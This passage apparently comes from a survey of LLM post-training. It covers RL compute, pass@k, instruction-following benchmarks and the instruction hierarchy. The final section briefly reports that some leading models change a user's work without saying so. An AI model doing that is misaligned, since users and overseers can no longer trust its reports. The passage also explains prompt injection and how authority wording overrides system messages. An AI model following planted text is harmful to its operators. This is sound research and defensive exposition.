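These comparisons are hard to turn into a compute-equivalent gain. That would require knowing how much compute went into each model and how many index points a tenfold increase adds. Anthropic also tested the models under different conditions, and the two companies measure loss on different text, so Claude's losses can't be compared with OpenAI's.

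Part of the improvement also comes from using more computation for each answer. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they reply, and GPT-4o doesn't. Davidson and colleagues accounted for this extra computation separately. They estimated that step-by-step prompting used up to 10 times as much computation per answer, and that choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker used 200 times as much. A developer comparing two models should therefore check whether the better one still performs better when both use the same amount of computation per question.

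Compute is also becoming a less stable measure. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. Ten times the compute of a 2023 model is therefore a smaller advantage than it sounds. Pre-training loss has problems as a replacement, too. Radar Digital cites an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in measured capability has not sped up nearly as much, and researchers don't agree on why.

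### When post-training stopped being small

InstructGPT's training took a small fraction of the compute used to train GPT-3. As late as June 2025, Patel and Kourabi's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described the labs' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small, especially compared with pre-training.

That no longer seems to be true of the leading companies. In the Cornell talk, Lambert showed an estimate by SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. In it, post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. The figures for later quarters are projections, and neither company has published its own figures.

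These percentages are not directly comparable with InstructGPT's 0.31%, which is the compute used to tune one model as a share of the compute used to pre-train it. The SemiAnalysis shares cover everything the two companies run, including models serving customers. Still, they are far too large for tuning to be a finishing step that takes little compute.

Lambert lists several reasons why reinforcement learning has become so expensive. Models now practise on tasks that take hours, and the long record of each attempt uses a lot of memory. Where no program can check the result, another language model has to grade it. Monitoring the models' reasoning for signs of trouble also takes computing, about 20% as much as the work being monitored, according to OpenAI.

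High costs change what a compute-equivalent gain means, because the standard calculation leaves out the cost of the technique. Suppose post-training costs *c* times as much as pre-training and has a gain of *G*. Then a developer gets

*G* / (1 + *c*)

times as much out of the total as from spending it all on pre-training. For InstructGPT, *c* was about 0.003, so it hardly mattered. With *c* at 8, a gain of 10 would be worth only 10/9, or about 1.1. The companies may still be spending sensibly, since some abilities might need far more than ten times the pre-training, or might never come from pre-training at all. But nobody should quote a large gain as proof that post-training is a bargain without also giving its cost.

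Epoch AI notes other reasons that post-training is difficult to scale up. It takes a lot of experimentation, particularly on large new models, and good training tasks take a long time to design and collect. Competition left OpenAI short of time, which helps explain why it did not apply more post-training to GPT-4.5.

### Counting successes over many tries

A large compute-equivalent gain does not show that tuning created an ability. A base model may already be able to do a task but rarely succeed, and tuning that makes it reliable will raise its score just as much as teaching it something new. Researchers try to tell the two cases apart by giving the base model many attempts.

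*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A base model that is right on 5% of attempts (its pass@1) has a 40% chance of being right at least once in 10 attempts (pass@10) and a 96% chance in 64 (pass@64). If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 60% per attempt, the tuned model leads by 55 points on one attempt but by only 4 points over 64, because the base model almost always produces a right answer in that many attempts. The tuning has then mainly saved the user from having to ask many times and pick out the right answer.

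The formula applies to one problem at a time, and models with the same average pass@1 on a benchmark can have very different pass@64 scores. A model that solves 5% of the problems every time and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 5%, but its pass@64 is still 5%. Researchers therefore estimate pass@k for each problem and then average the estimates.

Pass@k can understate a model's ability when the number of tries is small and overstate it when the number is very large. A model that succeeds on 1% of tries has only a 15% chance of solving a problem within 16 tries, but a 92% chance within 256. With very many tries, a model may also guess the right answer, particularly when there are only a few possible answers, so researchers sometimes read a sample of the successful attempts to check whether the reasoning is sound.

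### Evidence for both sides

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), models trained with reinforcement learning did much better than their base models on one try, but the lead often disappeared when both had many tries. The base models could find many of the same lines of reasoning. Qu also cites *Echo Chamber* (2025), which varied the pre-training data and found that reinforcement learning tended to amplify whichever patterns that data had put into the model.

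Yuan and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught models individual functions, such as *f* and *g*, without showing them the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning could then teach the models to combine functions, which was a new skill, and the models applied what they had learned in new settings.

*KARL* (2026), from Databricks' AI research group, tested agents that search large document collections. Its starting model was GLM 4.5 Air, which the model's developer had already post-trained, so the paper tests what further training adds. In one task, the agents wrote reports from a collection of nearly 27 million biomedical documents, and each report was scored on how many of the expected facts it contained. Three rounds of reinforcement learning raised the average score from 66 to 85.

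For this task the researchers used max@k, the best score among *k* attempts, instead of pass@k. A single attempt by the trained model was as good as the starting model's best of eight, and the trained model's best of two beat the starting model's best of sixteen. If training had only made good reports more frequent, the starting model should have caught up as the number of attempts grew. It had not caught up by sixteen attempts, but that is a small number, and it might have done so after several hundred.

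The same researchers trained another copy on questions that require finding one person or thing that fits several clues. They sorted the training questions by whether the starting model solved them in all, some or none of 16 tries, and trained only on those it solved sometimes. Afterwards, the model solved 37% of the previously unsolved questions at least once. The researchers take this as direct evidence of new ability, but some of it could be luck. A model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and then a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16 tries, with no training in between. Luck can't explain everything, because the model became less reliable on only 6% of the questions it had always solved, and it still solved all of those at least once.

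During a long search, the agent has to summarize what it has found so far to make room for more. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 44% to 54% when the untrained model did the searching but the trained one wrote the summaries. Training had therefore improved the model's summaries, even though nobody had given it examples of them. The trained model also looked at 37% more distinct documents for the same number of searches.

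### What a model can reach

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue that whether post-training elicits or creates an ability depends on the model's *accessible support*, the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a given budget of attempts, search and training. Post-training elicits an ability if it makes behaviours already in this set more frequent, and creates one if it brings new behaviours into the set. Li and Liu think the dispute is confused about methods, because people tend to assume that supervised training imitates and reinforcement learning discovers.

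A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability even before tuning, so almost nothing it writes afterward is new in the strict mathematical sense. Measuring added capability therefore requires a practical definition of "new".

They rewrite the previous section's KL-penalized objective as a free energy, a quantity from physics that balances energy against disorder, and training aims to make it as small as possible. In reinforcement learning, the energy of an answer is minus its reward. In supervised training, an answer has low energy if it is more common in the examples than in the base model's output. Both methods can then be seen as reweighting what the base model would have produced. Let *p*₀ be the base model and *q* the tuned one. For two answers *a* and *b* with rewards *R*_a and *R*_b, the best solution satisfies

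log(*q*(*a*) / *q*(*b*)) = log(*p*₀(*a*) / *p*₀(*b*)) + (*R*_a − *R*_b) / β

Reweighting can look like a sudden discovery. Suppose the base model gives a good answer, with a reward of 1, once in a million tries, and otherwise gives a bad answer, with a reward of 0. After training, the good answer appears about 2% of the time if β is 0.1 and 99.8% of the time if β is 0.05.

Li and Liu distinguish four situations. In the easiest, the base model already produces the behaviour often and the training examples cover it well, as is common with formats, styles and many kinds of instruction following. In *tail reweighting*, the behaviour is rare but appears in a large enough sample of outputs. In *barrier crossing*, the model must complete a series of unlikely steps before it can succeed. In the fourth, the behaviour is out of reach, so training has nothing to copy or reward.

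Reinforcement learning has its best claim to creating new abilities in barrier crossing. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right one time in ten, it will complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts, which is too rare to be useful for training. But if a checker can confirm each step and the model can try again from there, it needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. Li and Liu accept that such training can create abilities, but they attribute them to the search, the checker or the tools rather than to reinforcement learning alone. By the same reasoning, supervised training can add abilities if its examples come from a stronger model or a search. They therefore consider it unfair to compare reinforcement learning with supervised training on ordinary examples, because only reinforcement learning has had help finding good answers.

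Their paper makes a conceptual argument without experiments and gives no single way to measure accessible support. What counts as accessible also depends on the number of tries available. An answer that appears once in 100,000 tries is accessible to a company with a data center but not to someone typing into a chatbot. Claims that training did or didn't create an ability therefore mean little without a stated number of tries, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis depends on the chosen score and program length.

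### Predicting what reinforcement learning will do

Qu's *Primitives and Paths*, from November 2026, turns a similar idea into something a developer can measure before training. One measurement is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@k. The other is how well it performs each component skill when someone sets up that step for it. A task's weakest skill determines this second score, since one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution. The combination places the task in one of three regimes:

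- *Amplification*: the model has the skills and sometimes produces full solutions. Reinforcement learning should make it reliable, with larger gains on one try than on many.
- *Composition-limited*: the model has the skills but hardly ever combines them correctly. Reinforcement learning can teach the combination if the model succeeds often enough to earn some reward.
- *Acquisition-limited*: the model lacks some of the skills, and probably needs further examples before reinforcement learning can help.

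If a model solves a task but seems to lack the skills for it, Qu suspects a problem with the measurement. The model may have solved the task another way or memorized the answers.

On this view, Yue and colleagues studied tasks in the first regime and Yuan and colleagues studied tasks in the second, so their findings do not conflict. *KARL* is harder to place because its models trained on questions they could already sometimes solve, which suggests amplification, but they also improved at managing long searches.

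Qu tested the scheme with two simple operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Starting from 52718, F gives 27185, and G then gives 57185. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave copies of three small models different supervised training, then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them, which rewarded only answers with every step right. The table shows the percentage of 150 new problems that Qwen3 1.7B solved.

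| Supervised training | 1 try, before RL | 64 tries, before RL | 1 try, after RL | 64 tries, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 0.3 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 37.6 |
| F and G separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 | 18.0 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 | 89.3 | 98.8 | 100 |

The third row is the most informative. Before it saw examples of combining F and G, this copy performed each perfectly on its own but never combined them correctly, so it never earned a reward and learned nothing. After a hundred such examples, reinforcement learning raised its score on 64 tries from 18% to 48%, so the training did more than make the model reliable at problems it could already solve within 64 tries. In the last row, where the model already solved most problems, the score on a single try rose more than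 the score on 64.

Gemma 3 1B, trained on F and G separately, also solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning, yet averaged 48% on one try afterwards. This looked like an exception until Qu checked the training logs and found that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. Those rare successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to work. A developer who wants to predict whether training will work should therefore sample the model's answers to the training problems as well as to a test set.

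The experiment supports the first measurement much better than the second. In the second row, the model could not perform G on its own at all, but it still improved because it had learned to use G inside combinations. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that testing the skills separately predicts anything that pass@k does not. The models were also tiny and the task artificial. Real problems can be solved in many ways, and nobody has a definitive list of the skills they require.

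Even so, the results suggest a check that takes little compute and can be done before a long training run. If the model fails every time when given as many tries as the training will allow, more reinforcement learning is likely to be wasted, and the developer should first add examples, break the task into steps or reward partial progress. A high score after SFT is not a good substitute for this check. Qu cites a 2025 study, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, in which models with higher scores after SFT sometimes ended up worse after reinforcement learning, while pass@k with a large *k* predicted the final results much better.

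## Testing whether the model follows instructions

Most tests of instruction following score a single response to each request, because people usually want an instruction followed the first time. Leading models now pass almost all of IFEval, the most widely used of these tests. On ComplexIF, a harder test from 2026, the best model fully satisfied fewer than half of the requests. Much of the difference comes from the type and number of conditions in the requests and how the tester combines the results.

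### From a request to a score

A tester takes ordinary requests, such as one for a blog post about sleep, and adds one or more constraints, such as a minimum of 400 words. Programs called verifiers check the constraints that code can test, and a language model usually judges the rest, such as whether the tone suits children.

There are then two ways to add up the results. The *per-constraint score* is the share of all constraints that the model met. The *per-task score* is the share of tasks in which one response met every constraint. If *v*ⱼ is 1 when the response meets constraint *j* and 0 when it doesn't, the result for a task with *k* constraints is

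pass = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₖ

so a single failure makes the whole task a failure. Suppose a model meets each constraint 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet three together 0.8³ = 51% of the time and ten together only 11% of the time.

Failures need not be independent, though. A model that meets each of two constraints half the time could meet both in 50% of its responses, if the failures always coincide, or in none, if they never do. The per-constraint score is 50% in either case. When another program reads the response, the per-task score matters more, because one broken constraint may make the response useless. For a long report with twenty stylistic preferences, the per-constraint score is probably closer to what the reader cares about.

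### IFEval and IFBench

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts. Each prompt has one to three constraints, drawn from 25 types, and a program checks all of them. Each of IFEval's scores has a strict and a loose version. In an example from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), a response that opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with correctly formatted data fails the strict check but passes the loose one.

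The best models have little room left to improve on IFEval. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 passes 95.9% of the tasks under strict scoring. Pyatkin and colleagues noted when they introduced IFBench that even some models with 2 billion parameters score above 80%. Some developers also train for the test. Pyatkin and colleagues point to the Nemotron-4 340B technical report, which describes making training data from IFEval's constraint types.

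IFBench tests whether a model's skill at following constraints carries over to other types of constraint. It has 58 new types, some suggested by users and others written to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question. The researchers added these constraints to 300 unreleased requests from real chats, and people checked that each constraint made sense for its request. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50%.

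Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. In their training experiments, as they added more of IFEval's constraint types to a model's training data, its IFEval score rose but its IFBench score changed much less. This is better evidence of overfitting than the low IFBench scores alone, because the researchers also chose the new constraints to be challenging.

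### ComplexIF

Most prompts in both tests contain one or two constraints and a single message from the user. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, spread constraints over a conversation instead. They built the program-checked part of the test in five steps:

1. A language model takes a request from an existing test and removes every condition about the form of the answer, leaving only a topic.
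2. A model playing the user plans 4 to 10 messages about that topic.
3. Software draws one to three constraints from 54 of IFBench's types. The first goes into the opening message and any others into later ones. A model rewords them to sound natural, and a program throws the task out if a number or quoted phrase has changed.
4. A strong model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, writes the assistant's replies, and the simulated user reacts to them.
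5. The strong model writes up to eight final responses. The task stays in the test only if at least one of them meets every constraint.

The last step removes tasks in which the constraints clash with each other or with the topic. A task stays in the set if at least one of eight attempts succeeds, so a strong model may still fail it often. Claude Opus 4.6 later passed only 31.5% of the tasks in one try.

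After balancing the mix of constraint types and conversation lengths, Xu and colleagues had 1,245 tasks. A second part of the test has 1,471 tasks with rubrics, modelled on the expert-written rubrics in He and colleagues' AdvancedIF. A typical task has six yes-or-no criteria, and a judge decides about 80% of them. In both parts the tested model writes only the final response, and the earlier replies are the same for every model.

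The table gives per-task scores in percent for some of the 14 models. The first four columns of scores cover the program-checked tasks.

| Model | 1 constraint | 2 constraints | 3 constraints | All program-checked tasks | Rubric tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 48.4 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 31.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6 | 23.9 | 13.5 | 28.8 | 64.0 |
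| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 55.4 |
| Average of all 14 | 33.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 25.1 | 64.5 |

Many of the constraints are hard to meet even on their own. One requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order, and no Claude or open-weight model managed it in 369 attempts. Other failures are tiny. In a poem where each sentence had to begin with the last word of the one before, Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". The program rejected the poem, though a person might well have accepted it.

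The rubric criteria are much easier, and models met 90.6% of them. But tasks have 6.8 criteria on average, and models still miss at least one in about a third of the tasks.

The average score per constraint was 33.4% for tasks with one constraint, 40.1% for two and about 38% for three. Because adding constraints did not make each one harder to meet, Xu and colleagues attribute the falling per-task scores to the need to meet them all at once. The filter may explain the unexpected rise from one constraint to two. A very hard constraint is more likely to make all eight attempts fail when it is combined with others, so the pairs left after filtering would contain easier constraints. In that case, the test understates how much harder an extra constraint makes a task.

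The best score of 48.4% is not a good guide to what the newest models can do. The study tested five proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and nine open-weight models from the Gemma 4, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 models to build and grade the test but did not test them. No scores for newer models such as Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K3 seem to be public yet.

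Two testing choices also lowered the results. Eight of the open models ran without written-out reasoning, although turning it on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% in a separate trial. Empty responses, which made up about 4% of the proprietary models' attempts, counted as failures.

### How much depends on the judge

A program gives the same verdict on a response every time, but model judges differ. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same responses to the rubric tasks. A model's score varied by 5.0 to 8.7 points depending on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 was usually the most lenient and GPT-5.5 nearly always the strictest. That variation is larger than the 1.8 points separating Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Sonnet 4.6, so a rubric score means little unless the tester names the judge. The three judges still ranked the 14 models in almost the same order.

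They agreed less on individual criteria than it first appears. Any two judges gave the same verdict on about 93% to 95% of the criteria they judged. However, about 90% of those criteria pass under any judge, so two judges would agree about 85% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, agreement was 94.5%, which gives a κ of about 0.63, only moderate on a scale where 1 is perfect. Errors like these tend to average out over thousands of criteria, but a developer shouldn't put much weight on a single verdict.

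A judge may also favor its own work. GPT-OSS 120B scored itself 2.8 points higher than the other two judges did, but it scored some unrelated weak models higher by just as much, so Xu and colleagues saw no clear sign of favoritism. The evidence is less reassuring for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored both itself and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 8 points higher than the other judges did, compared with about 5 points higher for the average model. Opus also wrote the rubric tasks. Still, it came first under all three judges, so favoritism in grading can't fully explain its lead.

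### Do models forget instructions in long conversations?

Models seem to follow instructions as well in longer conversations as in shorter ones, within the range ComplexIF covers. Xu and colleagues found no decline between 4 and 10 user turns, and models met constraints from the opening message as often as those introduced later. The share of models solving a task rose by 0.53 percentage points per extra turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so a drop of more than two or three points over the whole range is unlikely.

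*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result in 50-turn conversations. The researchers took 1,446 constraints from real chats, such as being snarky or avoiding the word "and", and had GPT-OSS 120B judge every reply. They tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best overall. The table shows how far the per-task score fell between the first turn and the last.

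| Constraints | Average fall (points) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26 | 11 |
| Three, from the start | 38 | 24 |
| One at the start, two more added ten turns apart | 65 | 40 |

The last row exaggerates the effect of length, because those conversations begin with one constraint and end with three. But adding constraints during the conversation does seem to lower performance. Once all three were in place, models did worse than when they had received all three at the start.

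The difference in length, fifty turns versus ten, can't fully explain the disagreement. In another version of the test, the user replaced the old constraint with a new one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its starting level each time, so it must have been falling within those few turns. This also shows that a model can still follow a new instruction late in a conversation. Repeating an important instruction every so often is therefore worth trying, although Canaverde and colleagues tested only replacement.

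The difference more likely comes from who wrote the earlier replies. In ComplexIF a strong model wrote them, so the tested model's context usually contains examples of following the rules. In SEQUOR the tested model writes them itself, so once it breaks a rule, its context includes an example of breaking that rule, which may lead to more violations. Neither study tested this explanation, but it would be easy to test by giving the same model both kinds of history. ComplexIF's filter may also have hidden some forgetting, since it removed any conversation in which the strong model failed all eight times.

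Limits on how much text a model can take in explain a smaller part of the drop in accuracy. Some models in SEQUOR reached this limit, and the software then dropped the oldest turns, which may have included the constraint. But accuracy also fell by 27 points in a mixed version of the test, where every active constraint appeared within the last 15 turns.

The absolute scores in SEQUOR are less certain than the trend. When Canaverde and colleagues tested the judge on answers written to satisfy a constraint, it rejected 11.5% of them. If all those rejections were mistakes, and such mistakes are independent, a model that always met all three constraints would score only about 69%. But the researchers inspected only some of the answers by hand, so a few of the rejections may have been right.

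### Many constraints in one request

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with 1 to 12 constraints in a single request. There were 36 types, all checked by program. The average per-constraint score with *k* constraints closely followed

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

so each extra constraint made the others slightly harder to meet. With eight, models met each constraint 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. For 12 of the 15 models, the per-task score was below 50% with three constraints or fewer. GPT-5.5, the strongest, dropped below 50% at seven.

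The fitted curve for the per-task score is close to exponential, with each added constraint removing about 31% of the remaining successes. Vasileva calls this a phase transition, but the curve has no sudden break.

Averages over models can be misleading here. If every model had met each constraint independently 41% of the time, fewer than one response in a thousand would have met all eight. The real figure is much higher, probably in large part because the models differ so much. For example, if one model meets each constraint 75% of the time and another 25%, the first meets all eight in 10% of responses and the second almost never does, so the average is 5%. Calculating from their average per-constraint score of 50% would give only 0.4%. A developer should do this calculation with the score of the model in question rather than an average over models.

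Vasileva also looked for pairs of constraints that interfere with each other and found hardly any. Failures on different constraints were only weakly related, except where two constraints depended on the same thing, such as the number of sentences. Adding more constraints reduced compliance with structural constraints, such as exact counts, about twice as much as compliance with vocabulary constraints.

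Telling models to plan first did not help. Having them revise their work, or taking the best of five attempts, let them handle at most one or two more constraints.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Its test gives a model an outline for a document, with up to 80 constraints attached to particular sections. For example, a section on the history of an ice hockey championship must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.94 and Claude Fable 5 0.88. The researchers then kept the constraints on one section fixed and added more to other sections. With each step up in constraint density, the fixed section's score fell by 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3, but by 5.5% for the much weaker GPT-5 nano.

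Differences in scoring explain a good part of the disagreement. LIFT gives partial credit, while Vasileva's headline result requires every constraint to hold. A model with a 96% chance of meeting each constraint, independently of the others, would meet all the constraints in a document with 20 of them only 44% of the time, and in a document with 80 only 4% of the time. GPT-5.5's excellent LIFT score could therefore become a very low score if partial credit were removed.

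The constraints also apply to different amounts of text. In LIFT, a sentence has to satisfy only the few constraints on its own section. Vasileva's constraints all apply to the same response, which may be only 40 to 60 words long. Some are also stranger, such as requiring hidden messages or sentences that correctly state their own word count.

LIFT tests a similar situation with documents that have no outline and in which every constraint applies to the whole text. There were far fewer constraints, yet no model scored above 0.85, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored about 0.65. The two studies therefore agree fairly well where their designs overlap. Strong models can keep distant constraints apart but find it hard to meet many in the same piece of text. The exact scores need some caution, because GPT-5 nano tied with GPT-5.5 on these documents, which suggests that the scores partly measure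 something other than general ability. Goldstein and colleagues also did not check all of a task's constraints against one another, so some may have conflicted.

### Rewording the request

A model that passes a test prompt may fail a slightly different one. In a small trial by Dong and colleagues, changing a limit from "at most 600 words" to "at most 610 words" could make Qwen3 8B fail many prompts, even though the new limit is looser.

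IFEval++ measures this more widely by adding nine variants to each IFEval prompt. Three reword the request, three add a condition that doesn't count towards the score, and three change a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400. A model gets credit for a case only if it passes the original and all nine variants. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, and an old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 61.6% to 27.9%.

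Any model would score lower if it had to pass all ten prompts rather than just one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt independently, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time, so it was more consistent than that. Comparing the kinds of variant is more useful. Plain rewording caused GPT-5 less trouble than the other changes. It passed the original and all three variants in 90.4% of cases when the variants were reworded, compared with 88.7% when they changed details and 86.5% when they added a condition.

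The stricter score changed which models looked best. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on IFEval but 7th on IFEval++. The variants could help a developer choose between models with similar IFEval scores, though running them costs ten times as much as the original test.

When a program can check the constraints, an application could meet them more often by generating a few responses and showing the user one that passes. Dong and colleagues had models write several responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if any of them met the constraints. With three responses per prompt, Qwen3 4B outperformed the best open model in the study, the far larger Llama 3.3 70B, which had only one.

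### What a score leaves out

IFEval, IFBench and IFEval++ don't measure whether the response is good. The one-word explanation "config" from Yoon and colleagues' experiments met its constraints, so it would get full marks. Some testers have added basic safeguards. In *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, a response gets zero if it is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language. A fluent answer to the wrong question would still pass if it met the constraints.

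LIFT also includes criteria for what each section must cover, and these account for much of the score. The drawback is that it depends on a judge model, Gemma 4 31B. Measured against human verdicts, the judge's F1 score, which reflects both missed and false detections, was 0.73 out of 1.

A higher score on one kind of test may not mean that a model follows instructions better in general. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the constraints and verifiers that Pyatkin and colleagues had released for training. The model's IFBench score rose by 16 points, but its score on AdvancedIF, which uses experts' rubrics, fell by 1.8. The median length of its responses to a separate set of prompts also fell, from 114 words to 28.5. Testing with a second method not used in training would have exposed the problem.

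For nearly all the prompts in these tests, a single response can satisfy every instruction. The main exception is a set of 444 deliberately impossible prompts in Vasileva's study. In real use, a company's standing instructions can conflict with a customer's request. When they do, counting the constraints the model met doesn't show whether it followed the right instruction.

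## Settling which instruction wins when instructions conflict

If a bank's system message limits its chatbot to discussing accounts and a customer asks for a poem, the model can't follow both instructions, so it needs a way to choose. Developers have a rule for conflicts between sources like these, but models often break it. Models can also fail to follow an instruction when no other instruction conflicts with it, either because it differs from what they usually do or because training has made them tend to avoid what it requires. In the second case, some of the best current models change the work without telling the user.

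### An order of priority among sources

The usual rule is the *instruction hierarchy*, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024. System messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank the output of tools, such as a web page or file. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. The bank's customer can therefore ask for a shorter answer about an account, but not for a poem. Ranking tool output lowest matters because attackers can plant text that looks like an instruction in a web page or email, which is called *prompt injection*.

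The standard model design doesn't give the text after one message marker priority over the text after another, so training has to teach the ranking. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models on simulated conflicts, rewarding obedience to the higher-ranked message. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) surveys later work that teaches the ranking with reinforcement learning, such as IH-Challenge, a training set that OpenAI published in 2026. OpenAI also trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages.

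### What tests of the hierarchy find

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that giving the system and the user separate roles does not by itself produce a reliable hierarchy. Wording that suggested authority, expertise or general agreement influenced models more than the roles did. For example, "CEO requires" in a user message could influence a model more than the system message. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn this in pre-training, from text in which people defer to those in charge.

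Such failures are hard to explain because a system message differs from a user message in several ways at once. It comes first, has its own marker, and usually reads like a policy. Laddha and colleagues separated these factors by keeping the words of each instruction fixed and changing only how they reached the model. Each of their 1,080 scenarios has a task and up to five instructions that no response can satisfy together. In one, the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different way of writing field names. Qwen3 8B followed the tool result, which is below both the operator and the user in the hierarchy.

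The study covered 14 open-weight models of up to 122 billion parameters, most tested both with and without written-out reasoning, for a total of 26 settings and almost 1.9 million responses. Its percentages count only responses that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

Models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when each had its own message. A developer with two rules that might clash should therefore put the more important one first if both are in the same message, but can't assume that coming first will help across messages.

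In all 24 Qwen settings, when a policy in the opening system message conflicted with later instructions, the model followed the policy less than half the time. Qwen3 8B without reasoning followed it only 7% of the time. The gpt-oss models mostly followed it. But on tasks that involved choosing a tool or where to write a file, models in all 26 settings followed a policy less often when it was in the real system message than when the same text opened the conversation as a labeled user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

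A developer can also state the ranking in the prompt. In another experiment, each instruction had a priority number, and the prompt explained that the instruction with the lower number takes priority. Qwen3.5 9B followed this rule in 73% of responses without reasoning and 91% with reasoning. That is good for a small model, but the data rule out 95% reliability for each of the models tested, even with only two priority levels.

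These tests probably overstate how often models disobey an operator in a way the operator would mind. A company that asks for camelCase field names may be happy for a user to choose another style, while a company that forbids discussion of competitors probably wouldn't want a user to lift the ban. A plain instruction doesn't indicate whether users may override it. Companies can make this clearer by writing "even if the user asks otherwise" where they mean it, although the results with numbered priorities suggest that this won't always work.

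### Training on conflicts between whole tasks

The kinds of conflict in the training data seem to affect how well models follow the instruction hierarchy outside that data. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, divide a request into a goal, such as summarizing a paper, and constraints on it, such as using exactly three bullets. Two constraints conflict if the system message asks for three bullets and the user asks for five. A constraint conflicts with a goal if the system message forbids discussing prices and the user wants to compare them. Two goals conflict if the system message and the user set different tasks. Chen and colleagues, who work mainly at NVIDIA, found no conflicts between goals in OpenAI's IH-Challenge or in NVIDIA's own training set, HieraSuite.

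They generated 9,544 such conflicts by pairing simple text-processing instructions so that each applies to the message containing the other. In one example, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message is "Swap the case of every cased character for the system message." The model should return the user's sentence unchanged inside the tags. The wrong response is the system message with its case swapped, "eNCODE THE USER MESSAGE INSIDE TEXT xml TAGS."

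If *s* is the system message, *u* the user message, and *T*_s and *T*_u the operations they ask for, the two responses are

*y*⁺ = *T*_s(*u*) and *y*⁻ = *T*_u(*s*)

A short Python program carries out each operation, so nobody has to write or grade the responses. The researchers then trained on the pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), with *y*⁺ as the preferred response.

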